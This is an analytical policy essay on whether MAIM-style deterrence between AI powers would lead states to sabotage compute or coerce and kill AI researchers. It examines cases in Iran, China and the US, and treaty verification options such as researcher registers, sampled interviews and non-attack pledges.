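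Even people inside a company find these developments hard to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less information.

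Arnold, who thinks MAIM's main weakness is that states can't observe rival projects well, warns that this uncertainty could make a frightened state attack early. A state that waits and is wrong may lose everything. The same reasoning made doubts about the intelligence on Iran seem unimportant. A state could therefore decide that it can't tolerate a project that is still years from success.

### Can an attacker find the compute and stop it?

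At present, compute is much easier to find than a secret research idea. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state could not easily put them underground. The supply chain for the best chips is also fragile enough for a powerful state to interrupt it for months or years.

This could change if researchers learn to train models across many small sites or to get the same results with fewer chips. One of Delaney's readers assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year and calculated that a training run costing $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $130,000 in five years, and almost any government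 could hide the work.

A state that wants to dominate its rivals needs a better model than theirs. As long as more compute produces better models, that state has a reason to build the largest data centres it can. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the projects that other states fear most will tend to be the easiest to detect.

Keeping an AI project out of action is harder than finding it. MIRI says developers closely monitor a model's performance during training, so they may notice tampering early and return to an older saved version. A virus that destroys hardware would have to work on many kinds of equipment before anyone switched off the power. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only a small share of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other in secret, and both projects continue more slowly. MIRI's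 analyst had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development.

MIRI concludes that a state determined to stop its rival would have to threaten broader punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI does not mention researchers in this context, but a state that repeatedly damages data centres, only to see its rival repair them, may turn to researchers as a target that takes longer to replace.

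The stabilising measures may therefore protect researchers, even though none of the measures is about researchers. Visible, unfortified data centres in remote places give an attacker an alternative to killing people. If governments bury or disperse their data centres, they may make their researchers more attractive targets.

### Are the important researchers few and easy to reach?

Frazier argues that talent is the least protected of the five things AI progress needs. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips. Companies use cybersecurity to protect their data and algorithms, and trade secret law also covers the algorithms. Governments have long defended power plants. The United States has no comparable strategy for protecting AI experts, although some well-known executives may have bodyguards.

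Frazier cites DeepSeek as evidence that a few people matter a great deal. The Chinese company surprised American officials and investors in January 2025 with a cheap but powerful model, and he writes that only about 200 researchers were behind its progress. Citing the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he adds that about a quarter of them had spent time at American universities or other academic institutions. He infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by watching those 50 or so people and impeding their return to China, though he stresses that he is not recommending this.

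The figures support his claim that the group was small, but not that those 50 people were indispensable. Studying in the United States does not make someone important to a project in China, and about 150 of DeepSeek's researchers had no such connection. American officials would also have had to guess, perhaps years in advance, which visiting researchers would later matter. Tobey identified the same problem with choosing which nuclear scientists to attack.

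Frazier also cites pay. According to the head of OpenAI, a rival company offered many OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers suggest that AI companies consider some people very hard to replace. But a company may pay that much to get ahead by a few months, because the lead could be worth billions of dollars to it. A foreign government that wants to stop the project for good might gain little from delaying it by a few months.

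Resignations give a better idea of how a researcher's death might affect an AI company. Several of the experts Frazier lists had left OpenAI to start or join other companies, and OpenAI carried on without them. A murder would do more damage than a resignation, but a large AI company has more practice at replacing senior people than a secret weapons programme does.

The fear caused by an attack on researchers might have wider effects than the loss of the victims' skills. Frazier imagines an attack on several AI experts at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area. Other researchers might then stay away from work, leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. AI researchers could leave their jobs more easily than the Iranian scientists could, because most of them work for private companies and can legally resign. Intimidation might therefore drive more of them away, though some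 would join a competitor in the same country.

### Would losing them delay the project?

A researcher's death delays a project only if the project was waiting on that researcher's work. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. If so, the people who invent those algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than the people who buy chips.

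Epoch AI's estimate can show how researchers might make up for lost hardware. Suppose an attack leaves a project with a share *s* of its compute, while its algorithms continue to become six times more efficient each year. The project can then do what it could do before the attack after:

months to recover = 12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln 6

| Compute destroyed | Efficiency gain needed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
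| 50% | 2 times | about 5 months |
| 75% | 4 times | about 9 months |
| 90% | 10 times | about 15 months |

On these assumptions, destroying half of a rival's compute would delay the rival by less than half a year, even if it never bought another chip. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress for a year would mean that the project's efficiency rose about 2.4 times rather than six times, a loss of six months' progress. The rival could make up that loss with 2.4 times as much compute. A rich country might find chips easier to replace than researchers.

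The table probably understates the effect of attacks on compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Destroying a data centre would therefore also slow the researchers who use it. An attacker could slow progress on algorithms without hurting a researcher, so the importance of algorithms doesn't by itself show that killing researchers would be the better strategy.

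AI researchers' knowledge may also be easier to recover than a bomb designer's. Much of it exists as code and records of experiments, which other people can use after the researcher has died. Anthropic had METR remove from its report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic is right, a written description can pass on some of its most valuable knowledge. Skilled staff also rely on judgement they cannot write down, such as which experiments are worth running, but a project that lost them would still keep far more of their work than a secret weapons group that had lost both its designers and its archive.

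Automation could make individual researchers more valuable at first and then much less valuable. If 200 people share a project's research equally, losing five removes 2.5% of its staff. If AI takes over everything except choosing which experiments to run, and ten people do that, losing five of them removes half of the human judgement the project relies on. Once AI can choose the experiments too, losing all ten may do the project little harm.

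Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next generation of those systems. An attacker would need to know how far a project had automated this work, because the project may easily do without ten people who were indispensable a stage earlier.

Automation therefore complicates the argument that a sabotage strategy would lead states to coerce researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja would have states sabotage a project when AI began to do research without people, which is when killing researchers would achieve least. By then the attacker should target the compute. A state that wanted to slow the project by attacking people would have to do so earlier, when it had less evidence of a threat and a weaker excuse.

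MIRI wants states to act earlier for a different reason: it thinks that waiting until automated research has begun leaves too little time to respond. It would put the red line at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute. Those limits apply to equipment, so enforcing them would not require threatening researchers. But a state that adopted an earlier red line and failed to enforce it would face a rival whose AI research still depended on human researchers.

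Attacking researchers could also make the project more dangerous, because some of the people who understand a model best may be the ones trying to keep it under control. If the attacker fears that its rival will lose control of a superintelligence, killing these people or frightening them away could cause the disaster it wants to prevent. The attacker might be unable to tell from abroad which researchers speed up the project and which make it safer, especially if some do both.

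### Could the rival deter an attack?

Israel could kill Iranian scientists without fearing that Iran would destroy it in response. Iran's missiles and its armed allies did not stop the killings in 2025 or 2026.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each would have to treat an attack on the other's researchers as the possible start of a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The murder of one engineer is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but the victim's country could retaliate against the other's researchers, and neither government could be sure when the killings would end.

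The Cold War is somewhat reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union apparently did not kill each other's bomb designers, though each had good reason to want the other's programme to fail. Fear of retaliation may have restrained them, but nobody has fully explained why they held back, so governments cannot count on such restraint lasting.

Retaliation in kind may also be harder for the United States. Arnold argues that American companies, which operate in an open society, are easier to spy on than Chinese companies, which have close ties to their government and operate under much stricter surveillance. China could probably identify and reach important American researchers more easily than the United States could reach Chinese ones. The United States would then have to threaten a different response, such as sanctions or sabotage of Chinese data centres.

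Secrecy could weaken deterrence, because a state does not know whom to punish for a death that looks like an accident or an ordinary crime. An attacker may be able to deny a few killings, but they would achieve little. A campaign large enough to delay a major AI project would be much harder to conceal, because many deaths at the same company would probably reveal a pattern.

Killings might look more attractive to China if cyberattacks had failed and missiles seemed too dangerous. Delaney notes that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear, so even a conventional attack on a data centre might look like the start of a nuclear war. An assassination would not be mistaken for a nuclear attack. But China would still have gentler options, such as bribery, blackmail and the theft of models, which would cause less outrage if the United States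 discovered them.

Deterrence would be weakest after a war had begun. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The same is probably true of attacks on people, since Israel began killing scientists openly and in large numbers only once it was at war with Iran. In peacetime, the argument that MAIM would lead the United States and China to assassinate each other's researchers is weak, because killing enough of them to matter would be hard to hide and could provoke a dangerous response. The argument that it would encourage them to blackmail or pressure researchers is much stronger.

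### Which weaker states remain exposed?

A country that cannot retaliate is easier to attack, but it is also less likely to have an AI project that frightens a great power. The most advanced projects are in the United States and China, both of which can defend themselves. Few projects are therefore both intolerable to a rival and safe to attack.

By 2010 the basic technology of the nuclear bomb was more than 60 years old, and a middle-sized country such as Iran could try to reproduce it. Advanced AI may become affordable much faster. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a project that needs a superpower's resources today would need less than a thousandth of the compute in four years. A smaller state could then build a system that its neighbours considered a threat to their survival, even if it was far behind the best American or Chinese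 systems.

States with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to fight for them would be the most exposed. Iran is in this position, and its scientists already work under the threat of assassination. Israel might see an Iranian military AI project as another reason to attack them, whether or not the United States and China adopted MAIM.

Taiwan is exposed because its engineers make advanced chips that American AI companies need, so an attacker could harm an American project without killing anybody in the United States. MIRI describes American policy on defending Taiwan as "strategic ambiguity", which leaves China uncertain about how the United States would respond. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, is safer because the Netherlands belongs to NATO. But one of Delaney's readers said an attack on ASML could make direct Chinese strikes on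 the United States easier to accept.

The attacker may also be a country that has fallen behind in AI. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot compete with them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a country might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia would also have fewer leading AI researchers to lose if others retaliated in kind, and its nuclear weapons would make it dangerous to punish. A small country with a promising AI industry might not have that protection.

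Such a country could afford to guard its researchers. Frazier estimates that American witness protection costs a little over $80,000 a year per person. At that price, protecting 200 people would cost about $16 million a year, though he expects protecting AI experts to cost more because few would agree to live anonymously. He also suggests helping companies pay for security and creating channels for them to share warnings with the authorities. These measures don't guarantee safety, since attackers killed Fakhrizadeh even though he had guards.

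Protection also gives a government more control over the people it protects. Frazier wants any American programme to be voluntary, and warns that an expert's own government may be the greatest danger to him. His example is Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist who travelled the world to study crops. The Soviet government was keeping a file on him by 1929, fearing that he was conspiring with its opponents, and seized him during an expedition in 1940.

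## Have states already coerced AI researchers?

Governments have stopped AI researchers from travelling, refused them visas and bombed a university computing centre. But no public evidence shows that any state has killed a researcher because of work on AI. Iranian state media accuse Israel of three such killings, but no one has established that AI was the motive in any of them. The best-documented pressure comes from researchers' own governments, as it did for Nikolai Vavilov, but it is much milder than what he faced.

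### Limits on leaving China

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had strongly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, though they had not banned such trips. Anyone who went anyway had to report the trip beforehand and explain afterwards whom they had met. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, and that the United States might have one of them arrested as a bargaining chip. Many in China think it did this in 2018, when Canada detained a Huawei executive at American request.

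A few weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. It is less clear that the state ordered this, since the employer was doing it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported a stricter measure. China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to the American firm Meta. Manus had earlier moved from China to Singapore.

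These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are plausible because China has long made many officials, and some teachers, hand in their passports. AI was clearly the reason for the restrictions, but their main purpose was to keep knowledge in China, whereas Israel wanted to destroy knowledge in Iran. The Manus case comes closer to holding back a rival, since a founder who cannot leave China is less useful to Meta.

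### American prosecutions and visa limits

The United States has also restricted people who work on AI, but some of these cases are ordinary law enforcement. One way to distinguish them from coercion is to ask whether the person could have avoided the penalty by obeying the law.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. The prosecution may have helped the United States keep its lead over China, but it was not coercion of researchers in general, because he was prosecuted for taking the files and not for doing AI research.

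In May 2020 President Trump issued a visa rule barring Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. The rule covers AI along with many other fields. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. A student could lose a visa because of where he took his first degree, even if he had broken no law. The stated purpose was to stop China's military from acquiring American technology, so this was an attempt to hold back a rival by restricting people. The measure is still mild, because states have wide freedom to decide which foreigners to admit.

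American policy has been inconsistent. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is harder to classify. It began as a campaign against economic espionage, but prosecutors charged many academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs, not with theft. Several cases collapsed. The scientists could have obeyed the disclosure rules, but prosecutors had rarely treated such omissions as crimes. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the programme ended. About 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Most of the respondents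 did not work on AI, but the survey suggests that pressure meant to protect a country's technology can drive away the people who develop it.

### The bombing of Sharif University's computers

During the 2026 war, a state attacked computers that supported AI work. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is Iran's top university for science and engineering. Its president wrote in an open letter that a US-Israeli airstrike had hit the university's computing centre in the early hours of 6 April, destroying servers and decades of research data. An economics professor there told visiting Associated Press reporters that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

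The attackers' reason for choosing this building is less clear. The data centre supported Iran's AI platform and other digital services, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports that AI systems connected with defence research may have been the target. Israel gave a broader reason, saying it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian academic institutions. The professor called Sharif "a purely academic institution", but the European Union sanctioned it in 2012 for supporting Iran's nuclear programme.

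Sharif was also one of many universities hit. According to Middle East Eye, Iran's science ministry said at least 30 had come under fire. A missile destroyed a laser and plasma laboratory at Shahid Beheshti University three days before the strike on Sharif. If the attackers were bombing every campus they connected with the military, they could have hit Sharif's computing centre without caring much about AI.

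The professor said that all the students had already left, and the strike came at night, which suggests that the target was equipment rather than researchers. Iran chose a similar kind of target early in the war, when it struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). These attacks fit the prediction behind MAIM that states would target a rival's compute, although nobody has shown that either side was trying to stop an advanced AI project.

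Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that bombs could not destroy Iran's knowledge because it was not embedded in concrete. This is true of what the professors remember, but much less so of decades of data if the university kept no copies elsewhere.

The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that intentionally attacking an educational institution could be a war crime. The legality of the strike on Sharif depends on whether the university's servers were doing military work. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) fears that the idea of sparing universities in wartime is collapsing. Computing makes the problem worse because the same servers can run both student coursework and defence projects, and an attacker cannot destroy one use without the other.

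### The AI specialists killed in June 2025

Iranian state media say that Israel killed two AI specialists, Majid Tajan Jari and Mohammad Reza Zakarian, on 13 June 2025, the first day of the 12-day war. There is fairly good evidence that an airstrike killed Tajan Jari, but poor evidence that he was the target. An Iranian news agency reported that a building across from his home in the Marzdaran neighbourhood exploded and he died of his injuries in hospital. The Institute for Science and International Security says it does not know whether Israel targeted him or whether he had any role in the nuclear weapons programme.

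Tajan Jari was 35 and headed the AI commission of a chamber of commerce for young people. In *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France*, an article for the state broadcaster Press TV, Ramazani (2026) describes Tajan Jari's work on a robot that spoke Persian and English and a centre he co-founded to teach children programming. He had also invented image-processing systems for recognising faces, scanning cargo containers and checking the quality of steel. Facial recognition and cargo scanning have security uses, but Ramazani says the systems were in industrial testing and mentions no military work.

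The records on Zakarian conflict. An Iranian government letter protesting against the deaths of scientists lists Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, a 33-year-old engineer, as a leading AI specialist. Other reports named a Mahdi Zakerian Amiri, but when the institute searched for him, it found a scholar of international relations. It could not resolve the conflict. Ramazani writes that Zakarian died with his wife and two daughters, one aged five and the other seven months. He also says that Zakarian had a master's degree from Malek Ashtar University, where two of the nuclear scientists on the Israeli army's list had taught. The degree makes it a little more likely that Zakarian did military work, but it is weak evidence.

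Ramazani says both men died when a bomb hit a residential building in north-eastern Tehran. This is hard to reconcile with the news agency's account of Tajan Jari's death, since Marzdaran is in the north-west and the explosion was across the street from his home.

Israel's army named eleven nuclear scientists it had killed in that war, and neither of these men was among them. The army was trying to frighten other scientists at the time, so if it had killed an AI specialist to deter work on AI, it would have had little reason to hide it. Still, it may not have named everyone it targeted. If Israel did attack either man deliberately, the reason might have been his nuclear or other military work rather than his expertise in AI.

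### The death of Ali Ehsanian in Nice

The third case is weaker still, because the cause of death is not publicly known. Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian engineer, died in Nice, France, in spring 2026, and his body was returned to Iran on 11 June. Four days later Press TV published Ramazani's article. Ramazani writes that "all evidence points" to Mossad, but later acknowledges that "definitive public evidence remains limited." He names no witness or weapon and cites no medical finding.

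Ramazani gives four reasons for suspecting Israel:

1. Ehsanian died while Israel and the United States were at war with Iran.
2. His research could help armies coordinate drones and share limited bandwidth.
3. He had worked with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020.
4. In earlier assassinations, Iranian officials also spoke first of a suspicious death and blamed foreign services later.

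The first reason depends on a disputed date. Ramazani puts the death on 28 March, but quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as placing it on 13 or 14 April, after the truce of 7 April. Neither date fits Ramazani's statement that the body came home nearly six weeks after the death, because it came home almost eleven weeks after 28 March and more than eight weeks after mid-April.

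The second and third reasons would apply to many Iranian engineers. "AI pioneer" is also a generous description of Ehsanian. *EHSANIAN Ali*, a page from EURECOM, the French engineering school where he was a doctoral student, lists his thesis subject as machine learning for 6G wireless networks. His master's thesis was about the security of wireless signals. Such work can have military uses, but most of it concerns mobile phone networks. Ramazani himself says that Ehsanian's time with the defence ministry does not indicate that he designed weapons.

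The fourth reason is circular because it treats the lack of evidence as a sign that Iranian officials have evidence they have not yet revealed. An accident or an ordinary murder would produce the same lack of evidence.

French authorities have published no findings on Ehsanian's death. According to Ramazani, French police had not named him or confirmed a murder investigation, and prosecutors had announced no suspects. Bar (2026), in *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad*, writes that French police considered the case unsolved and had not ruled out murder, but had not publicly named him. Bar does not give a source for the police's view. Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'*, notes that Press TV gave no details of how Ehsanian died and is known for repeating the Iranian government's propaganda. Both articles appeared in Israeli media and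 rely heavily on Press TV's account, so they do little to confirm it independently.

Baghaei was more cautious than Press TV. In May he called the death "a very bitter incident", linked it to two other murders of Iranians in France, and raised the possibility of racism as well as terrorism. A racist murder would have nothing to do with Ehsanian's research. Israel could be responsible, since Mossad has killed people in Europe before, but nothing published so far makes that more likely than other explanations.

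### Dead and missing scientists in the United States

Ramazani connects Ehsanian's death with those of scientists in Iraq and Syria and of military engineers in Turkey. In the United States, a similar list of at least 14 people who died or disappeared over about four years has persuaded some that somebody is attacking American scientists. The theories blame foreign enemies, the US government or secret UFO programmes. Shields writes in *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists*, an analysis for the private intelligence company Grey Dynamics, that members of Congress took an interest, President Trump asked questions and the federal government opened an investigation.

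Shields finds no support for a coordinated campaign. Most of the people on the list worked in unrelated fields and had different levels of access to secrets, so it is hard to see why one attacker would want them all dead. The documented circumstances of each case also suggest more plausible explanations.

She also argues that the theory neglects the base rate, meaning the number of such deaths to expect when nobody is attacking scientists. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 100,000 Americans have jobs that would qualify them for the list, and suicide and murder kill 10 in every 100,000 of them each year, about half the national rate. The expected number of deaths over four years is:

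100,000 × (10 / 100,000) × 4 = 40

Accidents, sudden illnesses and disappearances would add to this. Anyone searching the news for suspicious cases could therefore find 14 even if no one had been assassinated. A list that includes more fields is easier to fill because it draws on a larger group of people.

This objection shows only that the total needs no special explanation. One of the 14 could still be a victim of a foreign state, and investigators would have to determine that from the evidence in that case.

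The base rate also helps explain why just four killings in Iran from 2010 to 2012 formed a convincing pattern. Scientists often die of illness or in accidents, but bombs hardly ever kill professors in their cars. Chance could not plausibly explain two such bombings on the same day. Ehsanian's death can't be compared in this way until somebody establishes how he died. In June 2025 airstrikes killed roughly a thousand people in Iran, and a few AI specialists could easily have been among them by chance.

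The death of a single AI researcher can also raise suspicion when no government is known to be involved. Irfan Al-Hussaini, who worked on AI at the chip company Nvidia, died at 32. The authorities found no evidence of foul play, according to Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Death of an Nvidia AI Prodigy Leaves Behind Bitter Accusations* (2026), but supporters in Silicon Valley and Bangladesh still do not want the case closed. Some of them demonstrated at a university in Dhaka in August 2026.

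## What would coercion of researchers mean for an agreement to limit AI?

An agreement that limited AI research would need a way to find out who does the research. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a new method of training AI models may exist only in a few people's heads and on their computers. Inspectors would have to know who was capable of such work, ask them what they were doing, and notice if several of them left their usual jobs at once. But a list of a country's most capable researchers would help anyone who wanted to recruit, threaten or kill them.

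Iran has made this complaint about UN sanctions lists and the IAEA, mostly on weak evidence. An AI agreement could give other countries better grounds for the same complaint, because inspectors might need to know much more about individual people.

### Would a state declare its researchers?

Suppose the United States and China ask a smaller country to give up the most advanced AI and name its 300 best researchers. If it agrees, it can keep using AI chips under supervision, and it avoids sanctions and perhaps attacks on its data centres. It also gets some assurance that its neighbours are not secretly racing ahead. In return, it has to trust that nobody will steal the list and that the governments entitled to read it will not misuse it.

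The names of many AI researchers are already public. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, count 2,708 contributors to six AI models. But a list of the 470 people who contributed to one model does not show which 20 would be hardest for the company to lose, or where they work now, while a register with job histories and interview notes might.

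What matters to the country is therefore the extra danger that the register creates. Let *B* be what it gains by declaring its experts, and *L* what it would lose if somebody attacked them. If *q*₀ is the chance of an attack without the register and *q*₁ the chance with it, the country should declare its experts when:

*B* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *L*

The following numbers are invented. The country values the benefits of declaring at 6 and the loss of its experts at 100.

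| | Chance of attack without register | Chance with register | Expected cost of declaring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any killing | 1% | 4% | 3 | declare |
| After one killing abroad | 3% | 12% | 9 | hide |

The killing could change the country's choice even if the victim was not on any register, because it would show that someone was willing to kill AI researchers. Any information that could help the killers would then become more dangerous.

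The country might also declare 280 researchers and leave out its best 20. Inspectors who found out would have to decide whether the country was cheating or frightened. Suppose 200 countries join, and 20 of them run secret projects and hide their key people. If only 9 of the 180 honest countries also hide people, 20 of the 29 countries hiding researchers are cheating, or 69%. If a killing frightens half of the honest countries into hiding people, the share falls to 20 out of 110, or 18%. Hiding a researcher would no longer be good evidence of cheating, and the cheats would have a believable excuse.

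### What the draft treaty asks of researchers

Scher and colleagues want to stop anybody from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several models available in 2025 exceeded. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. They would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

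To check this, American and Chinese officials might interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and keep track of their jobs. Auditors from the two countries could also work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because there are so few top researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. A smaller group would also be easier to attack.

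The treaty would require countries to make it a crime for researchers to break its rules, whereas a physicist cannot breach the NPT. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This is harsh, but it could protect researchers, because a government that suspected someone could ask for a trial, with evidence and a defence.

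The draft is much weaker on keeping researchers' details secret. Reports on them should be as confidential as possible, but the agreement's technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it received, including registers, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on checking compliance themselves. A smaller country would therefore give its researchers' names to the two governments with the most powerful AI industries and some of the most capable intelligence services. In a related draft, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an international agency would carry out the interviews instead.

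### Could an agreement limit only chips?

An agreement that dealt only with chips would not need a register of researchers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with such an agreement. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, companies would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare the two. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

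MIRI also wants to rely mainly on hardware. Its *Summary* (2026) explains that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas Nvidia designs most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML can supply. But MIRI does not think limits on chips would be enough, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a project needs.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. If the chips needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *r* each year, a project that needs 10,000 today will need only 100 after:

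years = ln(100) / ln(*r*)

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual improvement, which gives about four years. The sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimates gives about two and a half years. A sudden breakthrough could shorten this further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

An agreement that limited only chips would not expose researchers to coercion at first, but it might stop working within a few years. By then, governments would be looking for small projects that are hard to detect by their hardware, so they would have more reason to target people. Restricting research early could prevent this, but it would require monitoring researchers now.

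The agreement could reduce this problem by restricting institutions before individuals. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries begin by restricting the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Inspectors can check journals and budgets without knowing where researchers live. This approach would miss secret projects, but it would slow the open exchange of ideas that many of them depend on.

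Automation also makes a register less useful. Once AI systems do most of a project's research, inspectors would learn more from watching its chips than from watching its staff. They would then have to check how existing models were being used, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect that to be harder and more intrusive.

### Confidential records and protected interviews

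If an agreement does require researchers' names, the safest place to keep them may be the researchers' own country. International inspectors could read the files there and take away only their conclusions. The United States and China would have to trust those conclusions, but Scher and colleagues expect them to refuse.

Inspectors could also interview a random sample. Suppose a country has 5,000 researchers and secretly employs 200 of them, or 4%, on a banned project. If inspectors choose 100 people at random, the chance that they pick at least one member of the project is:

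1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The inspectors would need only 100 names at a time, and being chosen would not mark anyone as important. But this would fail if the country left the 200 off the list, and the inspectors would still have to notice when someone was lying to them.

Under the draft, a researcher's own government could oversee his interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect him from an American or Chinese official who tried to recruit him, but he could hardly report his government's secret project with its officials listening. A private interview would let him speak freely, but his government might later suspect him of spying. Using interviewers from an international agency, bound by law to keep his answers secret, would reduce this danger. Giving everyone in the sample a private interview of the same length would also reduce it, because nobody would stand out by asking for one.

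Scher and colleagues also want countries to offer asylum and safe passage to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers have reason to doubt such promises. Asharq Al-Awsat's *How Iranian Informants Were Failed by the CIA* carries a Reuters investigation based on dozens of hours of interviews with six Iranians whom Iran had convicted of espionage. The CIA responded that it does its utmost to protect people who work with it. An AI inspectorate would have neither the CIA's money nor its experience smuggling people out of hostile countries.

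### A promise not to attack researchers

Countries could also promise not to attack each other's researchers. The closest precedent is an agreement between India and Pakistan, reproduced in NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988). Each country promised not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, they tell each other where the installations are. The agreement does not mention the people who work there.

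India and Pakistan's promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities grew out of fear of such attacks. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might bomb Pakistani enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would retaliate against nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders announced the promise in December 1985, and their governments signed the agreement three years later.

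India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites has survived several crises. The countries exchanged lists of these sites for the 35th time in a row this January, less than eight months after they had fought each other (Husain 2026, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*). Mehmood found no verified case of either country attacking the other's nuclear sites, or planning to. Deterrence may explain much of this restraint, since each country could have retaliated in kind.

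Critics object that the lists could help an enemy choose its targets. Mehmood replies that each government decides which sites to include, and that the locations are deliberately vague. The only public lists, from 1999, give coordinates without seconds. He calculates that a site could be anywhere within a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres.

An AI agreement could copy this vagueness. A country might declare that an institute employs 140 people qualified to do restricted research, without naming them. That would be enough for a promise not to attack the institute's staff, but an inspector who had to interview them would need their names. India and Pakistan can tolerate incomplete lists because their agreement limits attacks, not nuclear programmes. In an agreement that limits research, an incomplete list could conceal a violation.

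A promise to protect people does not need a list. Governments could agree not to kill, injure, abduct or threaten anybody because of their work on AI. But breaches would be much harder to detect than the bombing of a reactor, because a killer can disguise a murder. Qaiumzadeh wants international scientific organisations to support independent investigations of attacks on scientists. A permanent team of investigators, with the right to see medical and police records, would make the promise more credible. It would also help to clear innocent governments, so that an unexplained death like Ali Ehsanian's would not wreck the agreement.

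Even a good investigation would not deter a country that had nothing to fear from being caught. The promise would probably work best between the United States and China, because each can hurt the other badly. Weaker countries most need the promise, but it would probably work worst for them.

### Guarding researchers

A country that did not trust such promises could guard its own researchers. Frazier suggests that the United States might offer to move a threatened expert from a rural area to a city with more police. Guarding many experts in one place would cost less, but he admits that enemies would also find them more easily. He also proposes that AI companies help senior staff report planned trips abroad, worrying emails and suspicious activity to federal agencies.

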